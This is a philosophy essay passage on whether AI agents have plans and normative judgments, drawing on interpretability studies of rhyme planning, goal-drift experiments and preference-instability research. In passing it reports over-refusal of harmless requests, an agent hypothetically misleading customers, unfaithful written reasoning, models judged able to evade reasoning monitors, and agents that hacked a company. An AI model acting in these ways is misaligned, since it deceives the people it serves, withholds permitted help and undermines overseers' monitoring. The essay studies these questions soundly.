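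That reply works only if the agent is stable within a session, and whether it counts as stable depends on why it changes course. If the baker writes that she is closing the shop and the agent stops work, that is what we should expect of an agent with a plan. But if she merely changes "please test the form" to "kindly test the form" and the agent stops dealing with payments altogether, it had hardly settled on anything. Goldstein and Levinstein ask for more research on how well models' strategies survive changes of prompt, and leave open whether language models have robust dispositions to act.

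### Quasi-plans

David Chalmers wants to discuss what language models believe without first deciding whether they have minds. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes them as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can appropriately interpret its behavior as that of something with the corresponding belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's remark that this is "exactly the same as interpretivism's definition of belief". But Chalmers is stipulating what "quasi-belief" means, not offering a theory of belief, and he leaves open whether a system with quasi-beliefs also has real ones. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-belief about the layout of the apartment and a quasi-desire to cover it.

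The following definition extends this approach to plans, going beyond what Chalmers says about belief and desire. A system has a *quasi-plan* to do something if we can interpret its behavior as that of an agent that has settled on doing it. To keep quasi-plans distinct from quasi-desires, we should also require that the behavior fit the roles Bratman gives intentions, such as leading the agent to look for means and not to reconsider whether to act.

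It takes more to have a quasi-plan than a quasi-belief. A vacuum cleaner that changes direction whenever it hits a wall may eventually cover the whole apartment, but nothing in its behavior suggests that it has settled which room to clean next. One that runs low on power in the kitchen, recharges and goes straight back to the unfinished half of the floor comes closer to having a quasi-plan. The baker's agent has one if it also ignores the slightly cheaper payment service. The table courier has one too, because the definition mentions only behavior.

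Chalmers proposes that researchers look beyond behavior and build a *thought logger*, which would use a system's computations to list its attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program has four entries: the goal of winning, a judgment that moving the queen to a certain square will probably win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Like Dennett's four steps for predicting a chess program, these entries lead from belief and desire to action, and none of them has to persist after the move. Chalmers counts intention as an attitude, so a fuller log could also include "settled on an attack on the king's side" and show whether that intention lasted from one move to the next.

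If the logger revealed that a system with a quasi-plan was only looking up entries in a table, philosophers might disagree about whether the quasi-plan was a real plan. Chalmers thinks there are several notions close to that of belief, and that disputes over which is *really* belief will be "at least partly verbal". The same could be true of "plan". If one philosopher uses the word for anything that plays Bratman's roles and another requires a process that reasons from step to step, they may still agree about everything the table does.

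Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires apply to too many systems. One could say that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, had a quasi-desire to know more about its user, yet talking to a modern model feels different in kind. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model's beliefs are real. The notion of a quasi-plan partly answers his objection, because a chatbot can seem curious in every reply without ever seeming to have decided where the conversation should go.

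His other objection is that a prompt telling a model to act as a villain can instantly invert its quasi-beliefs. He prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer". For plans, it matters where the prompt comes from. The baker is entitled to redirect the agent that works for her, so the agent can have a plan even if one sentence from her would end it. It would be much harder to maintain that the agent had settled anything if a sentence in an advertisement it happened to read had the same effect.

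### Dropping the asterisk

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, expects ordinary speech to change faster than philosophy. Since he counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of believing, he thinks an AI system without experiences could at best be an in-between case of belief. He therefore introduces *belief\**, which does not require experience. Roughly, a model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions from it and sticks to it unless it gets contrary evidence.

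In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that models of the time did not generally meet his conditions, though they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. This lapse is weak evidence about later models, but the conditions still apply to them.

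He imagines a robot nurse's assistant. Someone moves a patient's pills while the robot is away, and at pill time it rolls to the old drawer, finds it empty and asks whether somebody has moved them. People will want to say that it believed the pills were there. They will leave off the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce. In time, only philosophers will wonder whether robots "really" believe, and the word "belief" will have changed its meaning.

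"Plan\*" might lose its asterisk even sooner. Schwitzgebel includes experience in belief because we care about what people think and feel as well as what they do. A patient who asks whether the robot plans to bring her pills at eight mainly wants to know whether it will come, and whether it will find another way if the corridor is blocked. Experience still has some bearing on our interest in plans. A woman who learns that her friend took no pleasure in organizing her birthday party may be disappointed, but she won't conclude that he had no plan. Crediting the robot with plans therefore requires a smaller change in usage than crediting it with beliefs, though that change would not affect what the robot can do.

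### Suggestions, names and intentions

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever see no need to mark mental terms with an asterisk or a prefix when applying them to language models. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever's 2025 argument starts from the observation that language models answer questions and make suggestions, rather than from a theory of the mind. From this observation, they infer that the models have beliefs and desires. The same reasoning extends to plans. If the agent suggests a new payment service, gets the baker's approval and then installs it, it seems natural to say that the agent installed the service intentionally and had planned to do so.

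Cappelen and Dever's argument starts from the claim that language models "answer" and "suggest" in the sense that people do. A skeptic about the minds of language models will deny that the words apply in that sense. A sign that reads "No dogs" also answers a visitor's question in one sense, but it has no beliefs. The argument's strength is that the skeptic then has to explain why the words don't apply to models as they do to people, given that nobody consults a theory of planning before saying that a colleague plans to be late.

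Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words can have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them. They hold that language models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, and conclude that the models' outputs are meaningless.

Lederman and Mahowald rely on a similar connection between meaning and intention, but they argue in the other direction. Suppose a model writes a story in which it renames the French revolutionary Robespierre "Marion Starlight". The new name seems to refer to Robespierre. It can't have acquired this reference from the training data, where nobody had used it for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for someone, and here that intention could be the user's. But Lederman and Mahowald imagine a machine that feeds the model random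 prompts, one of which happens to request such a story. They think the name would still refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything. They take this as some evidence that the model itself has intentions.

One side is more confident that the output means something, while the other is more confident that the model lacks intentions. Lederman and Mahowald also mention a compromise in which most of a model's text inherits its meaning from human writing, but the names it invents refer to nothing.

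None of these answers settles whether the baker's agent has a plan. An intention to refer to Robespierre may last only as long as it takes to write the name, and it need not be part of a larger plan. Conversely, Lederman and Mahowald observe that on many views spiders and fish have intentions, though they have no words. Even if the agent's list were meaningless, it could still guide the agent from one step to the next, as a knot in a handkerchief can remind its owner of an errand.

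### Whose plan it would be

If there is a plan to add online ordering, several things might have it. One is the *model*, a fixed set of numbers that a company uses to serve many people at once. Other candidates are the machines that run the model, the particular conversation with the baker, and the character she seems to meet in it.

Suppose two chess opponents each ask the same model for help. The model's output sets out an attack for White in one conversation and a defense for Black in the other. If both plans belong to the model, it intends White to win and Black to win, which directly violates Bratman's norm of consistency. It is much more natural to find one consistent plan in each conversation.

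Chalmers reaches a similar view about quasi-agents in general, describing them as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". Congdon explains that a *thread* is a series of stretches of processing, each of which receives the conversation history from the one before. The quasi-agent can't be a single machine, because a conversation can move between machines without the user noticing. It can't be a single model either, because a company can switch models during a conversation, and this doesn't seem to destroy whatever the user was talking to. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, a forum post, repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which many computers around the world implement.

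Threads last long enough to have plans. A plan must persist to guide later action, whereas one run of the model produces only one token. Congdon thinks that if threads exist at all, they exist at the scale of a single run, with each token resulting from the model and the preceding text. Nothing that brief could plan a website. But a driver considered only at a single instant couldn't plan a trip either, and we still say that drivers have plans.

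Chalmers suggests that a neural network's inactive attitudes, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in its weights, and its active ones in its current activity. The plan that the baker's agent made an hour ago is in neither place if the agent is not working on it now, because the weights are the same for every user and the activity that produced the list is over. Only the text of the list remains to carry the plan from one step to the next.

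This limits what a language model can settle silently. Recall the courier who chose between two equally good bakeries and simply went to the east one on Friday. Suppose that a model faces the same tie and the program's random choice of tokens breaks it. Each later run starts from the text so far, so the choice can guide later steps only if it has left some trace there. The courier can make up his mind without a word. (A model might be built so that it breaks every such tie in favor of the east, but then it would have a fixed preference and would not need to settle the matter in advance.)

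The text is not the plan. If the baker prints the list and files it, the sheet of paper doesn't have a plan. If she closes the conversation overnight and the agent would carry on with the list when she reopened it, we can say that the thread kept its plan, as a sleeping person does. But if the company has meanwhile substituted a model that ignores old lists, the plan is gone even though the list is unchanged.

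The character is the remaining candidate for what has the plans. Chalmers reports that people often write to him about an entity, whom he calls "Aura", that they believe has emerged from their conversations and has projects of its own. A character's plans can differ from the thread's. In a story about a thief who plans to rob a bank and a guard who plans to stop him, one thread produces two characters with opposed plans. The thread takes no steps toward a real robbery, so at most it has a plan for the story. Aura's projects are different if they affect what the thread does for the user, for example by bringing the conversation back to a novel that Aura and the user agreed to write together.

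Congdon asks what becomes of such a character if the user orders it to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. For plans, at least, the user can find out by withdrawing the order and seeing whether Aura returns to the novel. If she does, her plan survived the interruption.

In Smallville, the file outlasts any single exchange with the model, and the surrounding program selects what to retrieve from it, so the planner is most plausibly the whole system of model, program and file. What counts as the planner can differ between AI systems, because it depends on what keeps the plan and acts on it.

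### What is left to the interpreter

These philosophers disagree about what would settle whether the baker's agent has a plan, and about how much the answer depends on who is asking. Where they discuss only other attitudes, the table extends their views to plans.

| | What settles whether the agent has a plan | What is left to the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationists, as Lederman and Mahowald describe them | Whether a plan explains its behavior well | How good an explanation has to be |
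| Chalmers | For a quasi-plan, whether its behavior fits the interpretation | Which of several notions deserves the name "plan" |
| Schwitzgebel | Its dispositions, including (for now) dispositions to have experiences | Which dispositions the word will cover in future |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | How stable its behavior is and, for representationalists, what its inner states do | Perhaps how to revise concepts that don't clearly apply |
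| Cappelen and Dever | Whether it really does things such as making suggestions | Nothing |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Whether it can have intentions of the right kind | Nothing |

Interpretationists go furthest in treating the question as one of interpretation, but even on their view people can get the answer wrong. Lederman and Mahowald imagine someone who talks to ELIZA for an hour and becomes convinced that it has beliefs and intentions. That person is mistaken, because the hypothesis that ELIZA works from a lookup table better predicts its errors. For Chalmers and Schwitzgebel, much depends on what we choose to mean by a word, though we can still misapply the word once we have chosen its meaning.

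Suppose the baker tries two agents, and both write the same list. After each connects the order form, she asks what comes next, and both reply that they will test it. She concludes that both have a plan. Then the payment service fails. One agent finds a replacement and resumes testing, while the other publishes the broken form and announces that the job is done. If the second agent also goes astray after every other small setback, the baker was wrong about it from the start, even though she had as much reason to credit it with a plan as she had with the first. Her purpose in calling its list a plan, whatever it was, made no difference to whether her customers could pay.

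## What experiments and incidents show about plans in AI systems, 2024 to 2026

The baker could tell her two agents apart only when the payment service failed. Researchers have other ways to find out whether anything in an AI system plays the roles Bratman gives to plans. They can alter a model's internal activity while it writes, put an agent under pressure during a long task, or compare a model's account of its reasoning with the computation that produced its answer.

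### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet by improvising and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by choosing the last word first and writing towards it. The finished couplet might be the same either way. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two with a causal test, under which a model plans only if it has an internal representation of the later word that is active early and influences the words leading up to it.

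Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had already found such a representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024 (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They used a second network to break the model's activity down into *features*, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, writing that the hunger was "a powerful habit".

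They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." When they injected "green" at different points in the carrot poem, it had an effect only at the line break.

This is means-end reasoning on a small scale, with "rabbit" as the end and "like a starving" as the means. The representation also resembles an entry in an IRMA agent's store of plans, because later steps draw on it. Although "rabbit" is not yet in the text, the model can use the representation active at the line break while it writes the rest of the line. A language model can therefore carry a choice forward without writing it down, at least for a few words.

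It is less clear that the model has *settled* on "rabbit". An agent that has settled on one option normally stops considering the others, but here "habit" is also active, and the model uses it when "rabbit" is removed. The model may just be keeping both words as candidates. Lindsey and colleagues also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had improvised the others or their tools had missed the planning.

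### Which models look ahead

Several groups have since looked for this kind of planning in models that anyone can download, and their results appear at first to conflict. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models and called such planning universal, even in models with only a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that models with up to 14 billion parameters seldom plan far ahead.

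Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Many earlier researchers trained probes to predict a model's later words from its current activity, and counted success as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. They require a representation that causes the model to produce the later word (*forward planning*) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (*backward planning*). Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Of the five models they studied closely, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed, and suppressing its features for "accountant" made it less likely to choose "an".

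In couplets, the same researchers found evidence that models represent a rhyme in advance, but little evidence that they choose the preceding words to lead to it. By changing the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, they could move the larger models to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. (Without intervention, these models rhymed correctly only about 60 percent of the time.) But the words a model wrote before the new rhyme did not make that rhyme any easier to reach than its original words had.

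Maar and colleagues tested the preparation differently. They took second lines that models had written, removed the last word, and asked the model to supply it without seeing the first line. It gave the original rhyme more often than chance, which is good evidence that the wording prepares for the ending, but not that the model chose the ending before it began the line. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that prepare only a short phrase, such as "in the night", so a model using them could start preparing halfway through the line.

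Results also depend on where researchers intervene. Maar and colleagues intervened at either the line break or the last word of the first line, whichever worked better. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the two places separately by replacing a model's activity there with its activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the replacement at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 48 to 78). It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, although a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. Those two models drew on the last word of the first line whenever it was needed. Interfering with that word would affect such a model's rhyme even if the model had not chosen one in advance.

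Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran the same kind of test on still smaller models. Replacing all the activity at the line break moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without it. He regards this as limiting how far the Anthropic result extends rather than refuting it, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger and he had to find his features by another method.

These experiments make it very likely that some language models choose a word and write towards it, and that others produce acceptable rhymes without doing so. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is not one of the models that plan.

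### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, bears more directly on the difference between plans and habits. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers estimated which pattern of internal activity tends to make the model output that word, immediately or later. They could then list the few words a model was ready to produce at any moment and replace one with another.

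Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model had "fight" on its list before it began the second line, which ended "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended "the morning light" instead. They used the same method on 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. These replacements produced the expected new answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

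Other tasks did not depend on these words. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, swapping numbers changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when it was asked how many characters a line contained, but did not change where it broke the line when it only had to continue the text.

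The contrast resembles Ryle's contrast between habit and intelligent practice. Continuing in Spanish is a fixed response to the passage, whereas many different processes can use the word "Spanish" to answer new questions. If plans in language models rely on such widely available representations and habits do not, then plans and habits would differ in mechanism as well as in pattern. The experiments only partly support this, because a representation that a passage is in Spanish is not a plan.

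In one experiment, a model had to choose an action. It saw a series of past choices between A and B, learned whether the last one had made it "happy" or "sad", and had to decide whether to repeat that choice or switch. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one was prominent among the words the model was ready to say, and swapping the two reversed its choice. The model had evidently selected a strategy, but it carried the strategy out immediately by answering with a single letter, so it never had to stick to it over time.

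### Keeping to a goal

An agent building a website has to keep to its plan for longer than a model writing a line of verse. *Technical Report* (2025) studies *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. The researchers exposed agents to competing goals, or first had them pursue another goal as a means to an end, and followed them over more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and something in the task pushed them off course, though some drifted much more than others.

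Later agents did better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents traded shares for a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximize its profits, and most of the recent models kept to this goal under pressure. The researchers then started some of them from the records of a weaker agent that had already drifted. These agents often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

An agent can keep to a goal under pressure without having a plan, although we would expect a planner to do the same. The instruction to maximize profits normally stays in the text that the agent reads, so the agent could reread it at every step, settle nothing in advance, and still never drift. A test for plans would have to look at the means. For example, if an agent has decided to buy shares in one company over several days, the test could check whether it reconsiders when a slightly better company turns up on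 the third day.

The inherited drift is harder to reconcile with planning. Suppose the bread courier wakes up with no memory, finds a diary that describes him spending his Fridays in the park, and goes there, although he has a note in his pocket with instructions to fetch bread. He is doing what he has apparently done before because he has done it before, which is closer to habit. The agent may mistake another agent's decisions for its own, since the record is its only way of knowing what it decided earlier. But a planner who reads an instruction to maximize profits should notice that the recorded course doesn't serve that goal.

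### Choices that change with the wording

The stability that worried Goldstein and Levinstein can also be measured in single choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between a short-term and a long-term option at ten time horizons, asking each question twice with the options in opposite orders. In the worst cases, which the paper calls catastrophic, a model picks the same option in both orders less than 10 percent of the time. Random choice would give about 50 percent, so a model that scores that low is choosing almost entirely by position. Relabeling the options from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y" usually mattered much less than reversing their order.

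Changing the setting can affect a model's choices more than rewording the question does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares models' choices between countries under two wordings and in several deployment contexts, the settings in which the model is supposedly working. Changing the context significantly shifted the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37 percent), while changing the wording did so in 10 percent.

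Even small effects can change a conclusion about what a model favors. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of political questionnaires, GPT-3.5 scored 2.125 points higher on the economic scale in Spanish than in English, but the difference vanished (−0.031) when the questionnaire was reworded. Yet across all the models, average answers to the individual questions under the two wordings correlated at 0.92 or above. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that models' preferences can also be circular, with a model picking A over B, B over C, and C over A.

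These results are strong evidence against crediting some models with stable preferences, but weaker evidence against crediting them with plans, because a plan can begin with an arbitrary choice, as it did for the courier with two equally good bakeries. Whether a model has a plan depends on whether it then sticks to its choice. The experiment with reversed options doesn't test this, because it compares two separate first choices. A better test would let a model choose, give it work that depends on the choice, and then show it the same options in the opposite order. If it kept its first choice without comparing the options again, its sensitivity to order would not count against its having a plan.

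A change in a system's choices is harder to assess across deployment contexts than across wordings, because a new job can be a good reason to choose differently. For example, a travel agent may recommend one country to a family and another to an investor.

### What a written plan is evidence of

The list the baker's agent wrote might be a *report* of how the agent reached its decisions, or an *instrument* that guides its later steps.

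Models' written accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then to explain how it had done so. It answered 95 and described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Inside the model, one pathway had estimated the sum at about 92 while another had calculated that its last digit was 5. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

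Models sometimes decide on an answer before writing the reasoning that appears to lead to it. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and other researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that rationalized those answers. Maar and colleagues count this as evidence for planning, since the model must already have been considering the answer when it wrote the steps towards it. If they are right, a misleading explanation can be evidence of a plan that it doesn't describe.

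A list can guide an agent even if it describes the agent's plan poorly, just as a knot in a handkerchief can remind someone of a task without describing it. The baker could check whether the list guides the agent by deleting "test it". If the agent still tests the form, the list was not what made it do so.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's acknowledgment of a "substantial decrease" in how well one can monitor the model through its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that, under adversarial conditions, models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning. It based this largely on tests in which it had instructed the model to evade them, and it had seen no evidence that the model concealed reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. The written reasoning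 of such a model can therefore mislead, but these tests don't show how often it does so when nobody has asked it to.

Models may also do some of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their activity through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own legibility than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Written plans would then be much weaker evidence, and researchers would have to rely more on a model's behavior and internal activity.

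Investigators usually have to combine the sources they have. For example, the nonprofit METR used records to investigate what OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve when they hacked the company Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

### The results against Bratman's roles

In the table below, "shown" means researchers intervened and the behavior changed as the role predicts. "Suggested" means the evidence fits the role but has another plausible explanation, and "untested" means none of these studies examined it.

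| Role of a plan | Inside the model | In behavior | In written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about means | **Shown** for a line of verse in Claude 3.5 Haiku; weak or absent in several other models | **Suggested** by lines that lead up to their rhyme, as Maar and colleagues found | **Suggested** by lists of steps, which may not reflect how the agent chose them |
| Resisting reconsideration | **Untested**, since nobody offered a model a slightly better rhyme halfway through | **Suggested** by trading agents that keep to their goal, though they may just reread their instructions | **Untested** |
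| Ruling out options | **Untested**; "rabbit" and "habit" were active together | **Untested**, since the studies record what agents chose and not what they declined to consider | **Untested** |

The evidence is strongest for the role of prompting thought about means. This role does least to distinguish a plan from a desire because, as Sinhababu pointed out, desires also make people think about means. The evidence is thin for the two roles that do distinguish them. It would be fairly easy to gather more, for example by measuring how much text an agent writes about an offer that conflicts with what it has already decided.

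### What would change an interpretationist's mind

An interpretationist could ignore much of this research. If Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B write equally good couplets, and their wording leads up to the rhyme equally well, the same interpretation fits both, whichever position in the text each model uses to produce the rhyme. A representationalist might say that only Gemma had chosen its rhyme at the line break. An interpretationist could also discount the 70 percent success rate in Anthropic's experiment, because injecting "green" changes the system. The result is then not part of the system's earlier pattern of behavior, just as what a courier does after brain surgery is not part of the pattern he showed before it.

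By contrast, an interpretationist who had credited these systems with a preference or an intention would have to qualify or withdraw the claim in light of the behavioral results. "It prefers the long-term option" is a poor interpretation of a model that takes whichever option comes first, because it fails when someone reverses the list. "It intends to maximize profits" predicts what a trading agent does under ordinary pressure but not what it does with another agent's records.

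Evidence about a system's internals can still change the interpretationist's verdict indirectly, by showing where to look for a failure. If researchers found that a trading agent resisted pressure only because one component reacted to certain phrases, they would expect it to give way when the pressure was worded differently. If it did, the interpretationist would have to account for that behavior, though not for the component itself.

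One experiment on the baker's agent could settle more than any of these results. If the agent ignored a slightly cheaper payment service until the baker asked for a comparison, but stopped work once she closed the shop, even someone who never examined its internals would need to attribute a plan to it to predict what it will do.

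## What follows for attributing normative judgments to AI systems

Suppose the baker's agent passes this test, and nobody doubts that it has a plan to finish her website. While working, it writes, "You ought to list the allergens on the order form." It may have made a judgment about what she ought to do, or it may only have produced a sentence that people use to make such a judgment.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that theories on which moral judgments express emotions, attitudes or desires seem ill-suited to the moral statements of AI systems. Planning expressivism belongs to the same family, but it fits machines better than a theory based on emotion does, because a system could settle what to do without feeling anything. It also leads to a short argument:

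1. To make a normative judgment is to have a plan.
2. Whether a system has a plan is a matter of interpretation.
3. So whether a system makes a normative judgment is a matter of interpretation.

Step 1 is Gibbard's theory, and the cases of the tax evader and the woman on the sofa already raise problems for it. The argument also needs "plan" to mean the same thing in both steps, but Gibbard's plans are closer to accepted norms than to Bratman's intentions. Someone who defends step 2 by pointing out that the agent ignored a cheaper payment service has shown something only about intentions. To reach the conclusion, she must add that accepting a norm is also a matter of interpretation. Dennett would add this, since his view covers every attitude, but someone who is an interpretationist only about intentions can't.

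The inference also fails if "a matter of interpretation" describes only how we find out about plans. A child can tell by looking that there is water in a glass, but not that there is H<sub>2</sub>O in it, even though water is H<sub>2</sub>O. If step 2 is instead a claim about what having a plan *consists* in, the conclusion follows.

The meaning of the conclusion then depends on what "interpretation" meant in step 2. If plans are useful fictions, so are normative judgments, including the baker's own. If they are objective patterns, as Dennett held in 1991, someone who credits the agent with a normative judgment can be wrong, except when two interpretations fit equally well. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention that language models may differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to them. Dennett's sense has the most support, because two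 agents that write the same list can behave quite differently afterward. In that sense, the conclusion is much less startling than it sounds and applies to people as much as to machines.

It also doesn't make right and wrong a matter of interpretation. On Gibbard's theory, when the baker says that misleading customers is wrong, she is expressing a plan against doing it, not describing anyone's plans. So whether the agent shares her judgment is a separate question from whether to mislead customers.

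### Twenty runs in a hundred

The baker has a second agent that answers customers' messages. Whenever anyone asks, it says that misleading customers is wrong and gives sensible reasons. She then runs 100 tests in which a customer asks whether a day-old loaf is fresh. In 80 tests the agent says the loaf was baked yesterday, and in 20 it says the loaf was baked this morning.

Whether the agent judges that misleading customers is wrong depends on what a normative judgment is and on what it takes to have an attitude. (For simplicity, "wrong" here means only that one ought not to do it.)

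| | Interpretationism | Functional role |
|---|---|---|
| **The judgment is a plan** | It judges so if "it is set against misleading people" predicts its conduct better than any rival. The 20 runs count against this unless they look like slips. | It judges so if some state makes it look for honest answers and discard misleading ones. The 20 runs raise the question of whether that state was missing or outweighed. |
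| **The judgment is a belief about a normative fact** | It judges so if the belief helps to predict what it says, infers and criticizes. A strong enough desire to sell could explain the 20 runs. | It judges so if a state with that content serves as a premise in its reasoning. The 20 runs show little either way. |

For an interpretationist who thinks that the judgment is a plan, Dennett's compression test shows why it matters more which runs contain false answers than how many do. Listing the 100 outcomes takes 100 bits. "Honest, with 20 exceptions" takes about 76, of which 7 state the number of exceptions and 69 identify the runs in which they occur. So even if the false answers fall at random, there is a real pattern of honesty, and she can treat the exceptions as noise. But if they fall in exactly the 20 runs in which the baker's instructions said to clear the shelves by closing time, "honest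 unless told to clear the shelves" describes all 100 outcomes in a few words and also predicts the next run. Unless something else in the agent's conduct shows that it was acting against its plan, that plan rules out misleading people only when the agent has not been told to clear the shelves.

If the judgment is a plan and plans are functional roles, researchers have to look at how the agent reaches its answers. They might find that it drafts an honest reply in all 100 runs but replaces the draft in 20 of them because of the instruction about the shelves. In that case, the agent had a state opposed to misleading people in every run, and the instruction overrode it in 20. Or they might find that the agent copies the baking date when it is given one and otherwise guesses "this morning". In that case, it had no such state, even in the 80 honest runs.

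An interpretationist who takes the judgment to be a belief can attribute it more readily. The belief that misleading customers is wrong may help her predict that the agent will criticize a rival shop's advertisement, or advise a trainee to admit that a cake has been frozen. If the agent also wants to sell bread, its 20 false answers are no more puzzling than a doctor smoking despite knowing the risks. The same account covers the tax evader, who believes that he ought to report his winnings but doesn't care.

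The last combination requires a state whose content is that misleading customers is wrong. This is hard to distinguish from a state whose content is that *people call* it wrong. A model learned to write from text in which people call things wrong, and either state would usually be equally useful for predicting the next word of that text. Researchers would have to find cases in which the two states lead to different answers.

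The value of the 20 runs as evidence therefore depends mainly on whether the judgment is a plan or a belief. The theory of attitudes affects where to look for further evidence.

### Weak will and borrowed values

A human shop assistant might also think it wrong to mislead customers and still do so one time in five, when the manager is standing behind him. We put this down to weakness because he also winces, runs after a customer to correct himself, or asks to work on another day. The baker could look for similar signs in the agent. When the customer replies, "Good, then I'll keep it until Thursday," the agent might take back what it said. Given the chance, it might ask the baker to drop the instruction about the shelves. If it does neither and keeps selling as smoothly as before, calling it weak-willed attributes to it a judgment that its behavior doesn't support.

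The comparison is imperfect because the assistant is one person who lapses repeatedly, whereas each test run starts with no memory of the others. If the thread is what plans, as Chalmers's account suggests, then 80 threads were honest and 20 weren't, and no single planner lapsed in a fifth of its encounters. The philosopher Lazar raises a related puzzle in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* A model's answers may vary from one sample to the next but converge on a clear result over many samples. He asks whether the variation makes the model morally incompetent or whether the combined result is its true answer, and suggests that a collective agent might exist only when engineers sample in a particular way.

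Suppose the baker sends every message to five copies of the agent and uses the majority's answer. If each copy independently misleads with a probability of 0.2, customers will get a false answer about 6 percent of the time. With 101 copies, they would almost never get one. But if the instruction about the shelves is the cause, the copies will mislead together because they all read it. Voting removes random errors but not this shared pattern. Whether the larger system is honest therefore depends on what she has built, not on how anyone chooses to describe it.

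The agent might instead be like someone who only repeats what others value. A travel writer may say that one ought to remove one's shoes at the door, meaning that people there expect it, and would change the sentence if the custom lapsed. To test this, the baker could tell the agent that, according to a survey, most people no longer see anything wrong with misleading customers. If the agent merely reports opinion, its verdict should change, whereas an agent that judges for itself may treat the survey as some evidence but should still be able to say what is bad about deceiving somebody.

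Lazar describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would do no harm. They added control cases in which refusing was justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, and Grok was about equally willing to help in both. Gemini and Claude distinguished the two better, though every model tended to defer to bad rules to some extent. A model that refuses whenever there is a rule looks like the travel guide, but "obey every rule" is also a plan, if a crude one, and many people live by something close to it. Lazar blames the models' training and thinks they can do better.

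### Disagreeing with an AI system

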